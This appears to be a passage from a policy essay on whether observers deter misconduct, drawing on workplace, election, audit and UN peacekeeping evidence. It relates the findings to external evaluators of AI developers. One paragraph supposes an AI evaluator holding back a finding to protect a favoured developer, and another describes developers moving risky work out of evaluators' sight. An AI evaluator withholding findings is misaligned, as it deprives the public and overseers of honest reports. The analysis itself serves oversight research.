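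Shimshack and Ward found that a fine on one mill reduced violations across the state by about two thirds over the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that had paid. The average fine was $48,000, which is small for a large industrial plant, so the mills were probably reacting to the evidence that the regulator was willing to punish. The regulators also took 44 milder formal actions, such as orders and notices of non-compliance, but these had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on their neighbours.

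This suggests that an auditor who only tells a company it has done something wrong may have little effect, but it is less clear that the same holds for one who tells the public. Shimshack and Ward looked at notices of non-compliance and did not study what happened when a violation reached the local newspaper. With only 44 such actions to examine, they could also have missed a moderate effect. An AI evaluator that gives its findings privately to the developer resembles the regulator sending a notice, while one that publishes them in terms the developer's staff and customers understand is closer to OSHA issuing press releases.

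But the paper mills also cast some doubt on the OSHA result. Every press release about a workplace near the cutoff announced a fine of around $40,000 or more, so nearby employers may have been reacting to the threat of a large fine rather than to the publicity. Johnson considers this possibility, and the difference between areas with strong and weak unions counts against it, since a fine costs an employer the same in both. But that difference doesn't rule it out. Workers can complain to OSHA, and a complaint can trigger an inspection, so strong unions might make a fine more likely as well as making publicity more painful.

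Avis and colleagues describe a study of public hospitals in Buenos Aires that raises the same difficulty. The prices hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15 per cent after the government began circulating price information. Exposure could explain the drop, since purchasing managers could no longer hide overpaying, but the government was also cracking down on corruption at the time, and the managers may have been afraid of losing their jobs.

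### Recommendations that a regulator can adopt

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States, can compel witnesses to give evidence but cannot order the changes it recommends. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation, rail and road-safety regulators, the Department must by law reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The Board publishes whether it considers the reply acceptable and can keep the recommendation open for years.

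An aircraft manufacturer has good reason to take a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board seriously, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may make it binding. The manufacturer may prefer to fix the fault early, on its own terms. In that case it acts without being ordered to, but only because the FAA could issue an order.

The National Transportation Safety Board's influence is weaker where the regulator does not act on its recommendations. After two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the Board began to call for technology that automatically stops a train when the driver fails to. It repeated the call after later crashes. Congress did not require the technology on many main lines until 2008, almost forty years after the Darien collision and weeks after another in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The railways did not finish installing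 it until the end of 2020.

Cars provide an example closer to AI. In 2017, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the Board asked six carmakers to prevent drivers from using automated steering and speed control in conditions the systems were not designed for. Five replied. Tesla still had not done so more than two years later, and the Board's chairman complained publicly. Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to add stronger checks on drivers' attention, after an investigation by the road-safety regulator, which can order recalls.

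The share of the Board's recommendations that recipients eventually accept is therefore a poor measure of its power. The Board may ask for what it expects to get, acceptance may come decades late, and recipients would have made some of the changes anyway after a widely reported crash. A better measure would be how often companies adopt recommendations that no regulator is likely to impose, and Tesla's lack of response is one discouraging example.

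### The conditions for a report to work

The reports that changed conduct mostly described breaches of existing rules that a layperson could understand, such as a missing guardrail, bacteria in the water, or a withdrawal with no receipt. Nobody had to settle a scientific dispute before deciding that something was wrong. AI evaluators often lack this advantage, as when METR disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold.

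The reports also reached people with their own reasons to use them. Union members wanted safer workplaces, and Brazilian prosecutors wanted convictions. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are probably its own researchers and its large business customers, who could ask for a delay or a stronger safeguard. A report written mainly for other evaluators may never reach either group in a form they can use.

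Exposure also worked in these cases partly because the observed parties expected more reports. Water utilities had to publish every year, and their improvement lasted. Avis and colleagues contrast their results with those from Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption only for a short time. A developer has more reason to change its habits if an evaluator will return for the next release than if it examines only one.

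However, every one of these observers had an authority behind it with the power to punish. OSHA could fine the employers named in its press releases, and the water utilities were reporting breaches of enforceable standards. Brazil's auditors could hand their evidence to prosecutors. Even in the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, the reports went to a regulator that could close a factory. These studies therefore measure what exposure adds to enforcement, but not what it would achieve without enforcement.

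An auditor with a regulator behind it is powerless only in the sense that it cannot compel anyone. The party it observes still has to consider what the regulator will do with its findings. The Safety Board's record is good evidence about an AI evaluator that reports to an agency able to delay a release, if a law ever creates such an agency, but poor evidence about METR or Apollo Research as they worked in late 2026. Better evidence about them comes from the employers who responded to organised workers and those who ignored the same publicity because their workers were weak.

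An evaluator that no regulator backs can still supply one of the missing conditions. Before testing, it could ask the developer to state publicly which result would make it postpone the release. If the developer then got that result and released the model anyway, the evaluator could report a broken promise, which staff and customers can recognise without understanding the test.

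## When misconduct moves out of the observer's sight

An observer can report only what it saw or could work out from records. A party that fears exposure can therefore behave better, or it can move its risky or forbidden conduct to a place, time or form that the observer does not watch, which is called displacement. A political party that wants false votes can stuff ballot boxes at a polling station without an observer, or add false names to the electoral register months before observers arrive. It can also give up on false votes and frighten opposing voters into staying at home. An AI developer could likewise take risks at stages of development that no evaluator tests.

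Displacement makes observers look more effective than they are. Suppose ten polling stations would each have 100 false votes without observers, and observers go to five of them. Party workers add only 40 false votes at each observed station but make up half of the loss elsewhere, so each unobserved station has 130. The total falls from 1,000 to 850, which means the observers prevented 150 false votes. But someone who compares the two groups finds 90 fewer false votes per observed station and concludes that the observers prevented 450.

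The comparison can also understate what the observers achieved. If news of the observers makes party workers cautious everywhere, misconduct falls at the unobserved stations too. To tell which error has occurred, a researcher needs another group of places too far from any observer to be affected.

Elections offer the best evidence on this because a country has thousands of polling stations, many governments publish each station's results, and researchers can sometimes randomly assign observers to stations.

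### Armenia's missing votes

The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) had 233 observers at the first round of Armenia's presidential election in February 2003. They and others saw people stuff ballot boxes, buy votes and intimidate party witnesses. Most of the fraud favoured the incumbent, Robert Kocharian. The OSCE gave each team of observers a list of polling stations to visit and kept the lists secret. The staff who wrote the lists knew little about the stations except where they were.

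Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, treated the choice of which polling stations observers visited as close to random and compared visited stations with unvisited ones. Kocharian's share of the vote was about 6 percentage points lower at the visited stations in the first round, and about 2 points lower in the runoff two weeks later.

The choice of stations was not truly random. Observers reached about 70 per cent of stations in the capital but only about a quarter of those in one northern region, so the result could partly reflect where Kocharian was popular. However, allowing for whether a station was urban and whether it was near the disputed territory of Nagorno-Karabakh, where Kocharian came from, reduced the difference only from 5.9 to 5.5 points.

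The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* also warns that observers might change the vote without preventing any fraud. Something like this seems to have happened in Indonesia's 2004 presidential runoff, when Hyde helped the Carter Center, an American monitoring group, send observers to randomly chosen areas. Few people expected fraud, yet the incumbent did better where observers went, perhaps because polling officials followed the rules more closely. Deterrence is the more likely explanation in Armenia, where observers saw so much cheating.

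How much fraud the observers prevented in Armenia as a whole is less clear. Kocharian won 49.48 per cent in the first round, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff. Observers had visited about two fifths of the stations. If they lowered his share by 6 points at those stations and changed nothing elsewhere, they lowered his national share by about 2.5 points, more than enough to force the runoff. But if his supporters made up those votes at other stations, the observers may have reduced his national share very little. Comparing observed and unobserved stations cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because the fraud could have moved to any unobserved station.

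The secret lists would have made such a response hard to plan, though not impossible once the observers were on the road. A first-round visit also lowered Kocharian's vote share at that station by about 4 points in the runoff, even if no observers returned. Officials there may have expected another visit. Outside the capital they had some reason to, because stations visited in the first round were twice as likely as others to be visited in the second.

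### Ghana's voter register

A later experiment in Ghana measured displacement directly. In August 2008, Ghana's Electoral Commission opened voter registration for 13 days before that year's elections. It expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million, which brought the provisional register above the estimated adult population. Some people had registered again by mistake after losing their voter cards, but the two main parties also accused each other of transporting supporters to register illegally. Officials could not check anyone's identity, and the authorities almost never prosecuted false registration.

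For *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln worked with the Coalition of Domestic Election Observers, an alliance of Ghanaian civic groups. They randomly chose 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 to receive none. Within the 13, they randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas, the small districts that make up a constituency, and sent observers to the registration centres there. The observers arrived unannounced and usually stayed for an hour or two on the first visit. They could talk to officials and party workers but not interfere.

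This design allowed a comparison between an unobserved area near an observer and one in a constituency that had no observers. Voter registration grew by about 26 per cent in the average area between 2004 and 2008. The table shows how much lower the growth was in constituencies with observers.

| Electoral area in a constituency with observers | Growth in registration, compared with constituencies without observers |
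|---|---|
| Observer present, none in other areas within 5 km | 7.6 points lower |
| Observer present, and one in another area within 5 km | 5.9 points lower |
| No observer present or within 5 km | 4.1 points lower |
| No observer present, but one in another area within 5 km | 1.4 points lower |

Observers reduced registration in the areas they visited by about 3.5 points more than in unobserved areas of the same constituency. But having an observer in a neighbouring area raised an area's registration by about 2.7 points. Party workers seem to have driven some of their passengers past the observed centre to the next one. This became less common with distance, which is consistent with limited petrol and time.

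The observers still prevented more registrations than they displaced. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the 13 constituencies would have had 4,600 more registrations without observers. If the same held across the country, observers in a quarter of all areas would have reduced registrations by 87,000, more than the final margin in that year's presidential election. They warn against relying on this figure, because their constituencies were not a representative sample and parties might respond differently if observers were sent across the country. The general fall of 4.1 points across constituencies with observers is also less certain than the other results, because a fall that large could arise by chance about 9 times in 100 if observers had no such effect.

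When Ichino and Schündeln ignored where the neighbouring observers were, they found no detectable effect of observers. The average unobserved area in a constituency with observers had almost one observed area within 5 km, so registrations displaced from nearby observed areas nearly cancelled out the general fall in registrations. A researcher without data on these distances would have concluded that the programme had failed.

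Observers might instead have affected registration by making officials stricter. Ichino and Schündeln tested this with a survey two months later. About 60 per cent of officials in areas that had received observers said staff asked people for identification, compared with 56 per cent elsewhere. Stricter officials would not explain the extra registrations nearby either.

### From fraud to intimidation

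Four years later, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016) tested in *Electoral Fraud or Violence* whether parties in Ghana change their methods as well as their locations. They studied the December 2012 presidential election in 60 constituencies and randomly assigned observers to more than a thousand polling stations. Each observer stayed at one station from opening until the count, wearing the coalition's T-shirt and cap, so party workers could see which stations had an observer and phone each other about it.

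Asunka and colleagues used turnout as a sign of fraud, because ballot stuffing and multiple voting raise it. At about 4 per cent of the stations, more people had apparently voted than were on the register. Turnout was 4.5 percentage points lower at stations with an observer. Intimidation of voters or officials occurred at 5 per cent of observed stations, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

Observers reported intimidation at their own stations. For the other stations, researchers asked party agents and polling officials afterwards, and counted an incident only if both people they asked agreed that it had happened. A party agent might hide an incident that an observer would report, in which case the true difference between the two groups of stations would be larger.

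To look for displacement, Asunka and colleagues varied the share of sampled stations in a constituency that had observers (30, 50 or 80 per cent), then looked only at the unobserved stations. If parties were moving their misconduct, these stations should have been worse in constituencies where more stations had observers.

In closely contested constituencies, intimidation at unobserved stations was 24 percentage points more common where half the sampled stations had observers than where 30 per cent did. In constituencies that one party dominated, it was less common where more stations had observers. Asunka and colleagues argue that frightening voters is useful where many of them might support the other side, but in a party's stronghold it mostly frightens the party's own supporters. Fraud should be easier to move within a stronghold, because the party has friendly officials at many stations.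 The researchers found only statistically weak evidence of this.

More observers therefore reduced fraud in contested constituencies but left total intimidation about the same. In strongholds, they reduced intimidation but made little difference to total fraud. A mission that measured only fraud at the stations it watched would have missed both failures.

Where 80 per cent of the sampled stations had observers, intimidation at the remaining stations rose by only 10 points, less than half the rise where 50 per cent had them. This fits the explanation badly, because if observers push intimidation elsewhere, more observers should push more of it. Parties may have run out of unobserved stations to move to, or these constituencies may have had too few such stations to measure the change accurately. Asunka and colleagues also had no constituencies without observers, so they could not measure how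 much intimidation the first few observers had displaced.

These observers had more support than most AI evaluators. They texted a national centre, which could alert the police and legal officials to serious incidents. Even so, parties in contested constituencies found other places to intimidate voters.

### Cheating before the observers arrive

Researchers who assign observers to polling stations by lottery cannot detect misconduct that moves to an earlier date, because a government that closes newspapers in the spring affects every station in the autumn, with or without an observer. They have to compare whole elections instead, which brings back the selection problem.

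After the OSCE condemned Armenia's 2003 election, Kocharian's government changed its methods. By the 2007 parliamentary elections, it was encouraging biased media coverage and pressing government employees to campaign for it. Its supporters won, and the monitors judged the election acceptable. The political scientists Simpser and Donno use this as the leading example in their study, which is summarised in Wilson Quarterly's *Are election observers obsolete?* (2012). They examined 944 elections worldwide between 1990 and 2007 and found that competent election monitoring was followed by declines in the rule of law, the quality of administration and media freedom.

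Simpser and Donno argue that this happens because foreign governments punish visible fraud on election day more readily than earlier manipulation, which is harder to prove. In 2004, for instance, the United States and the European Union did not condemn Ukraine's presidential election until evidence of false counting appeared, even though the government had already attacked independent media and someone had poisoned the opposition candidate. A ruler who can no longer stuff ballot boxes may take control of a court or a television station instead. This may do more lasting harm, since the court remains under the ruler's control after the election.

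This correlation may have another cause. Monitors may go where a government is already becoming more repressive, and so seem to cause a decline they only witnessed. *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* notes that local experiments tend to find that monitors help, while comparisons between countries often find no benefit or even harm. It suggests this is partly because observers do not normally go to places at random. But both kinds of study could be right, because the experiments count fraud on election day and the comparisons measure the condition of institutions afterwards. Observers could reduce fraud at the stations they visit while pushing governments towards methods that the experiments do not measure.

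### Auditors of public money

Public officials also change their methods when auditors check their spending. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied Indonesian villages that had money to build roads. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors were certain to examine their project. Engineers then dug into the finished roads to estimate what they had really cost, so Olken did not have to rely on the villages' accounts. Less money went missing where the audit was certain, but project officials gave more jobs to their relatives. Auditors checking receipts would find it hard to object to these jobs if the relatives had really done the work.

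The experiment measured both the original offence and the misconduct that replaced it, which few studies of observers do. The villages still gained if hiring relatives harms them less than losing the money, and it probably does if the relatives do the work. So displacement makes an audit useless only if the new conduct is at least as harmful as the old.

In Chile, an audit programme seems to have discouraged good practice. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz examined how public bodies chose between buying goods and services by open auction and by direct contract with a supplier. Auctions have more rules, so auditors had more chances to find a breach. After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions and signed more direct contracts, even though auctions are meant to make purchasing more open and competitive.

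Even an honest manager will prefer another method to auctions if auditors find fewer small procedural faults in it. AI auditors could have a similar effect if they check a developer's written safety commitments closely, because a developer that makes fewer commitments has fewer to break.

### The election monitor's curse

Observers who find fraud must decide whether to announce it, and announcing it can be dangerous. In *The Risks of Election Observation*, von Borzyskowski (2019) links criticism by election monitors in Africa to violence after the vote. This link does not by itself show that monitors should be more discreet or stay at home.

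In *The Election Monitor's Curse*, Luo and Rozenas (2018) argue that this conclusion may be backwards. In their model, an incumbent decides whether to cheat, and the losing side then decides whether to accept the result or fight it. The losers are more likely to fight if a monitor announces fraud. An incumbent who expects this has less reason to cheat, and with fewer stolen elections there are fewer fights.

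An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that without monitors, 50 of 100 incumbents cheat. The losers cannot tell which elections were stolen, so they fight after 30 per cent of stolen and clean elections alike. With monitors who report honestly, only 10 incumbents cheat, and the losers fight after 8 of those elections. They also fight after 2 of the 90 clean ones, because a few losers refuse to believe the monitors. The number of elections followed by violence falls from 30 to 10, but the share of stolen elections followed by violence rises from 30 to 80 per cent. Someone who looked only at the elections that monitors condemned would blame the monitors for that violence.

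Monitors cannot deter fraud without making exposed fraud more likely to cause a fight, because incumbents cheat less only when they fear that fight. If exposed fraud were no more likely to cause a fight than hidden fraud, 50 of the incumbents would still cheat.

An election monitor has to be willing to publish bad news. Once an election has been stolen, a monitor who wants to prevent bloodshed is tempted to say nothing, because the fraud has already happened and announcing it may get people killed. But if incumbents expect the monitor to keep quiet, they will cheat, and the monitor's concern about violence ends up causing more of it. Luo and Rozenas therefore find that a monitor who is indifferent to violence can be better at preventing it.

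In the model, a monitor that cares about violence can still be effective, but only if it is moderately biased against the government. The bias offsets the temptation to stay silent. It has to be moderate because a monitor that condemned every election would give incumbents no reward for holding a clean one. A monitor that is indifferent to violence has no such temptation to offset, so it is effective only if it is unbiased.

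Real monitors do not always meet these conditions. Kelley (2010), in *Election Observers and Their Biases*, used case studies and a worldwide dataset to show that politics sometimes influences their verdicts. In another model, by Svolik and Chernykh, the opposition learns more from a condemnation when the monitor is strongly averse to making false accusations. But an incumbent has less to fear from a monitor who seldom condemns anyone.

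Luo and Rozenas show what could happen, but they do not measure how many conflicts monitors have caused or prevented. Their argument still matters when an observer is judged by the trouble that follows its reports. Like the peace-loving monitor, an AI evaluator could be tempted to hold back a finding because publishing it might hurt a developer it considers safer than its rivals. Developers that expected this would have less reason to be careful.

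### Choosing a friendlier observer

A government can also change who reports on its misconduct rather than move the misconduct. In monitor shopping, it invites lenient observers alongside strict ones, or instead of them, to get a better verdict. This works because most governments can decide which foreign observers to let in.

Three organisations observed Kazakhstan's 2004 legislative elections. The OSCE and the Council of Europe reported serious irregularities, while the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, reported only minor shortcomings. Daxecker and Schneider write in *Election Monitoring* that the Kazakh electoral commission quoted the favourable report at length on its website and picked the kinder passages out of the other two. The president's party kept its 60 per cent of the vote, and no large protests followed.

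The tactic can fail if the observers agree. In Peru in 2000, all three missions the government had invited condemned the presidential election. Widespread protests followed, and President Alberto Fujimori resigned and fled to Japan.

Daxecker and Schneider used data on election monitoring from 1980 to 2004 and found that governments were more likely to have a mixture of strict and lenient observers if their earlier elections had been flawed or if they depended heavily on foreign aid. One would expect this of governments that fear a bad report but cannot risk refusing observers altogether. Governments with such a mixture were also better at avoiding the unrest that usually follows a fraudulent election. Daxecker and Schneider matched similar countries to make the comparison fairer, but matching cannot account for everything that makes a government choose lenient observers.

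Lenient observers have since become more common. Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, identified 141 organisations that had monitored national elections since 2000. They call an organisation low-quality, or a "zombie", if it is neither willing nor able to report fraud. Such groups observed about 23 per cent of elections in 2000 and 39 per cent in 2020. The OSCE criticised Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election, but one of these groups declared that the vote had met the OSCE's own standards.

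But not every government that admits a lenient observer is hiding something. Bush and colleagues found only limited evidence that less democratic governments host more of these observers. Countries with close ties to Russia, and members of regional organisations made up mainly of authoritarian states, were more likely to host them. South Africa, a democracy, has hosted the same lenient regional monitors as Zimbabwe. Some governments may accept these observers out of diplomatic obligation and receive a softer verdict without having sought it.

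### Whether the softer verdict works

Conflicting reports seem to protect governments. In *Competing Verdicts*, Morrison, Savun and colleagues examined 115 countries that were not liberal democracies between 1990 and 2012. They found that protest and other resistance after an election were less common when monitors disagreed publicly. Monitors may disagree most about borderline elections, which would have caused less protest anyway, so the researchers also ran a survey experiment in Turkey. People who read conflicting verdicts thought better of the election and were less supportive of protest than people who read only the criticism. Participants were randomly assigned what to read, so borderline elections cannot explain this result, although saying in a survey that one would protest is much easier than protesting.

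A more recent experiment compares two ways a government can respond to critical election observers, by attacking them or by citing a more lenient observer. In *Blaming the Refs*, Özkaraca and Pratt (2026) asked about 1,000 Kenyans to imagine a disputed presidential election in 2032. Some read that the African Union or the European Union had judged it not free and fair, which lowered their rating of the election by about 2 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Some of these people then read the government's reply. In one version, the president accused the observers of bias and ignorance. In the other, the government cited a favourable report from the East African Community, a regional body with a reputation for leniency.

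Neither reply improved the average rating. Strong supporters of the imaginary president found the replies convincing, but opponents thought even less of the election after reading them, and the two reactions cancelled out. This differs from the result in Turkey. In the Kenyan experiment, the favourable verdict was part of the government's own defence, which may have made opponents suspicious.

Özkaraca and Pratt then put 205 current and former American foreign-policy officials through a simulated White House meeting about the same election. The critical report lowered their confidence in the vote by about 25 points out of 100. The Kenyan government's attack on the observers restored about 8 of those points, and the favourable report from the East African Community had a similar effect. If the replies had made no difference, results this large would have appeared by chance between 6 and 9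 times in 100, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Only about 2 per cent of the officials the researchers contacted took part.

The attack also harmed the government, because officials who read it became less willing to continue American aid, while those who read the favourable report did not. A government that wants to keep its aid may therefore do better to seek a favourable report from a second observer than to attack the first. The officials also had less direct knowledge of Kenyan politics than the Kenyan respondents, and so had less information to help them judge between two observers who disagreed.

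## What observers did in armed conflicts

Observers in Armenia and Ghana reduced cheating at the places they visited, even if some of it moved elsewhere. Unarmed observers in civil wars seem to have a worse record. In the best-known statistical study, combatants killed more civilians where the United Nations had more observers. If the observers caused the additional deaths, sending outsiders who can only watch and report may be worse than sending no one.

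### Troops, police and observers

A UN peacekeeping mission can include armed troops, police and military observers. The observers are usually unarmed officers who watch the combatants and report what they see. An observer who sees a militia entering a village can radio headquarters but cannot stop the militia.

Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, compared month by month the number of UN personnel of each kind with the number of civilians deliberately killed in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Twelve of the 36 conflicts had a UN mission (Shannon, guest post *Meg Shannon*). Some missions had up to 30,000 armed personnel, while others had only unarmed observers. Earlier studies had often treated all missions alike, so researchers could not tell whether a failure was due to peacekeeping in general or to a mission that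 was too weak.

In *The Effectiveness of Peacekeeping during Civil War*, Blocq (2014) describes researchers who found fewer killings where missions had more troops and police. Several thousand troops and several hundred police were associated with a dramatic fall. Missions with more observers had more killings, and the researchers concluded that observers "exacerbate victimization". Blocq also notes that police appeared more than ten times as effective per person as troops.

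In *Beyond Keeping Peace* (2014), Hultman, Kathman and Shannon studied battle deaths in all African civil wars from 1992 to 2011, including the deaths of soldiers, rebels and civilians caught in the crossfire.

| UN personnel | Civilians deliberately killed, 1991–2008 | Deaths in battle, 1992–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| More troops | Fewer | Fewer |
| More police | Fewer | No clear difference |
| More observers | More | More in some analyses, fewer in others |

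The last entry in the table is a reason for caution about the other observer result. Observers were associated with significantly more battle deaths in some analyses and significantly fewer in others. Because the direction of the estimate depends on the analysis, it is poor evidence that observers make battles either more or less deadly.

The finding on civilians has held up better. It reappears in worldwide conflict data from 1993 to 2014, which also cover missions sent by regional organisations such as the African Union. Governments killed more civilians where UN observers were present, even after allowing for the number of UN troops and police, the previous month's battle deaths, the country's population and how long the conflict had lasted. Governments killed fewer civilians where there were more troops and police, whether the UN or a regional organisation had sent them. Rebels killed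 fewer civilians only where there were more UN troops and police.

One explanation for that difference is that governments fear condemnation and prosecution, while rebels mainly fear armed resistance, which UN forces may be better equipped to offer. But if governments feared condemnation that much, observers should have reduced government violence too, since they mainly gather evidence for condemnation. Either governments fear condemnation less than this explanation requires, or something else hides the observers' effect.

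### Whether the observers caused the killing

The selection problem alone could produce the observers' result, because the UN may send observers just as a war is about to get worse. Suppose two wars each have 20 civilian killings in May. The UN learns that an army is preparing an offensive in one of them and sends observers there. In June that war has 60 killings and the other still has 20. The observers seem to have caused 40 deaths, although the offensive was coming anyway. Adjusting for the previous month's violence doesn't solve this, because both wars had 20 killings in May.

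Troops often arrive later than observers. In the Democratic Republic of Congo around 2000, governments hesitated to contribute troops while the peace process was stalled, and the US Congress blocked some of the money. If observers arrive while a war is getting worse and troops arrive after it has begun to calm down, the observers will look harmful and the troops effective even if neither makes any difference.

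This probably does not explain the good record of troops, because the UN tends to enter violent wars, which counts against troops in any comparison. In the six months before a typical UN mission began, the fighting and the targeting of civilians had killed close to 100 people a month, compared with about 10 before a typical mission by another organisation. More than 80 per cent of UN deployments also began while the conflict was still active. The good record of troops is therefore fairly convincing, but the same tendency could explain some or all of the bad record of observers.

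Observers may also make deaths easier to count. Suppose combatants kill 100 civilians a month in a remote province and outsiders learn of 40 of the deaths. After observers arrive, killings fall to 80 a month, but outsiders learn of 56. Recorded killings have risen by 40 per cent even though actual killings have fallen by 20 per cent. AI developers' incident counts have the same weakness. In armed conflicts, however, troops and police also bring outsiders into remote places, and recorded killings fall when they arrive. Better counting can therefore explain the result for observers only if observers are much better than troops at finding bodies, which they may be, since it is closer to their job.

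A large number of observers may also be a sign of a weak mission. Observers make up just over 2 per cent of the average UN mission, so if a mission has many for its size, the Security Council may never have meant it to do more than monitor. Combatants may then conclude that no soldiers are coming. In that case, the harm would come from the Council's reluctance to act, which the observers only reveal, so withdrawing them would not save lives.

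The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Do UN Peacekeepers Stop Atrocities* raises a similar problem about South Sudan, where mass atrocities took place in the presence of UN forces. In a reply, *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon argue that the violence might otherwise have been worse. They may be right, but the same could be said in defence of any observer present at a disaster, so the argument needs support from comparisons with similar wars. Such comparisons are favourable for troops and mostly unfavourable for observers, though the results for observers have too many other possible explanations to establish that the observers did harm. The safest reading is that unarmed observers have not been shown to protect civilians during a war.

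### When both sides want the agreement to last

Observers are more likely to succeed once the fighting has stopped. According to Blocq, research has fairly consistently found that peacekeeping makes peace last longer after civil wars. Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist whose work is central to that finding, argues in a 2008 book that small missions with both sides' consent often do as well as larger ones authorized to use force.

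After a ceasefire, each side may want peace but fear that the other is preparing an attack. A commander who hears gunfire across the line has to decide whether to shoot back. If an observer can tell him within an hour that it came from a wedding, he doesn't need to. The observer helps because the commander would rather not fight. During a war, the commander already knows that the other side is attacking him, so an observer's report of the attack changes little.

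The need for consent makes the evidence harder to interpret, because sides that allow observers in may already be more committed to peace. It also limits what observers can achieve, since they have to leave if either side withdraws consent.

AI developers could be in a similar position to the two commanders. Suppose several of them promised to postpone a dangerous kind of training, and each would keep the promise as long as its rivals did. A rumour that one had broken it could start a race. Even without the power to stop training, an evaluator inside each company could show that the rumour was false. Evaluators would not help with a developer that wanted to race from the start.

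### How the hope of rescue can start a war

The statistics don't show how an observer could make violence worse, but research on humanitarian intervention offers one possible explanation. Kuperman (2008) argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that outsiders who promise to protect a threatened group encourage some of its members to rebel, and that the government then takes revenge on the whole group.

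Most groups that suffer discrimination do not rebel. In one worldwide count, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged groups were fighting a guerrilla war of medium size or larger in 1995. Rebellion is dangerous, partly because governments often respond to it by killing civilians. In at least 30 of the 44 mass killings between 1943 and 1988 in another count, the victims' group had first challenged the state's authority. The prospect of foreign help lowers the expected harm from rebelling and raises the chance of winning. If the help then comes too late or is too weak, civilians die in a war that would not otherwise have happened.

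Insurance can encourage both carelessness and fraud, and Kuperman sees both in rebellions. Rebels may accept a high risk of retaliation, or may try to provoke it so that pictures of dead civilians will bring in foreign armies. In *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, Kuperman sets two conditions for calling either one moral hazard. The rebels must fight because they expect retaliation to bring an intervention that lets them win, and they must have considered the deaths of their own civilians tolerable.

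His main examples are Bosnia and Kosovo. Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia. After Serbia revoked the province's autonomy in 1989, the Albanians resisted peacefully for eight years under Ibrahim Rugova, running their own schools and clinics. In late 1997 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) rose to prominence by repeatedly shooting Serbian police.

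Kuperman interviewed leaders of both the peaceful movement and the rebellion to find out why resistance turned violent. They were counting on foreign intervention. They expected massive retaliation if they rebelled, believed that Serbia would hold back if they stayed peaceful, and did not think they could defeat the Serbian army alone. Hashim Thaçi, a founder of the KLA, later admitted, "We knew we were endangering civilian lives, too, a great number of lives."

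These admissions are unusually direct evidence of motive, and they don't flatter the people who made them. But the rebels gave these accounts after winning, when a desperate gamble could look like a plan in hindsight. Kuperman also chose two cases that had both rebellion and intervention. A fuller test would include groups that had reason to expect rescue but stayed peaceful.

In December 1992, President George H. W. Bush threatened to intervene if Serbia used force in Kosovo, and Bill Clinton repeated the threat the next year, but the Kosovo Albanians did not rebel for about another four years. Kuperman attributes the timing to stronger Western condemnation of Serbia in 1996 and 1997 and to weapons that became available from neighbouring Albania in 1997. Grigorian (2006), in *Third-Party Intervention and Escalation in Kosovo*, finds no visible change in outside powers' behaviour when the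 Kosovo Liberation Army emerged. The dispute is hard to settle because it depends on how the rebels interpreted foreign statements at the time.

### Three replies

Grigorian accepts that a threat to intervene can make a minority more radical, but argues that this only partly explains a war, because the government hears the same threat. If the government expects foreign armies to help the rebels, it should offer the minority better terms, and the two sides should reach a different settlement without fighting. One therefore also has to explain why the government did not give way.

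Grigorian's explanation is uncertainty about what each side would do. Serbia had grounds to doubt that NATO was determined to fight, because the US House of Representatives had approved sending troops to Kosovo by only 219 votes to 191 and Clinton had ruled out a ground war. Western leaders did not expect Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, to respond to bombing with mass expulsions. Kuperman also lists misjudgement among the reasons a government might fight on, along with leaders' private interests and the wish to discourage other minorities from rebelling. So the two accounts differ mainly over whether the promise of rescue was the cause of the war or one of several things that the parties misread.

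Another objection is that "moral hazard" is the wrong term, because it implies hidden conduct and rebels who shoot policemen do so openly. Western governments could see what the KLA was doing and could have made their support depend on its restraint. On this view, they were like an insurer that watches a warehouse owner remove the sprinklers and still pays for the fire damage.

This objection seems right about Kosovo, but the danger is still real. Better monitoring would not have removed it there, because the monitors' findings did not change what the rebels could expect to gain. AI developers' conduct, however, is usually hidden, so better monitoring could help if somebody acts on what the evaluator finds.

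Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell*, use a mathematical model to test whether a better-designed promise of intervention could avoid the problem. They find that it could encourage rebellion much less if the intervener is fairly neutral and decision-makers face consequences other than outsiders strengthening their opponents. For example, the individuals who order atrocities could be punished. They conclude that, with suitable institutions, a stronger commitment to stop atrocities would lead to fewer of them.

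An invented example shows why neutrality matters. Suppose a rebel group values independence at 100, would suffer losses of 40 in a war, and has a 10 per cent chance of winning alone. Its average gain from rebelling is 10, which is less than its losses, so it stays at peace. If foreign armies fought on its side and raised its chance to 60 per cent, the average gain would be 60 and rebellion would be worthwhile. If outsiders instead protected civilians without helping either side to win, the chance of winning would stay at 10 per cent. The group would still prefer peace if this protection reduced its losses to 15, but not if it reduced them below 10. Neutral intervention is therefore less likely to encourage rebellion, but it still can.

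In practice, interveners may find it hard to stay neutral. An army that stops one side's massacres usually helps the other side win, whatever its intentions. An unarmed observer can stay neutral more easily, but still has to work with governments that may not be neutral.

### The verifiers in Kosovo

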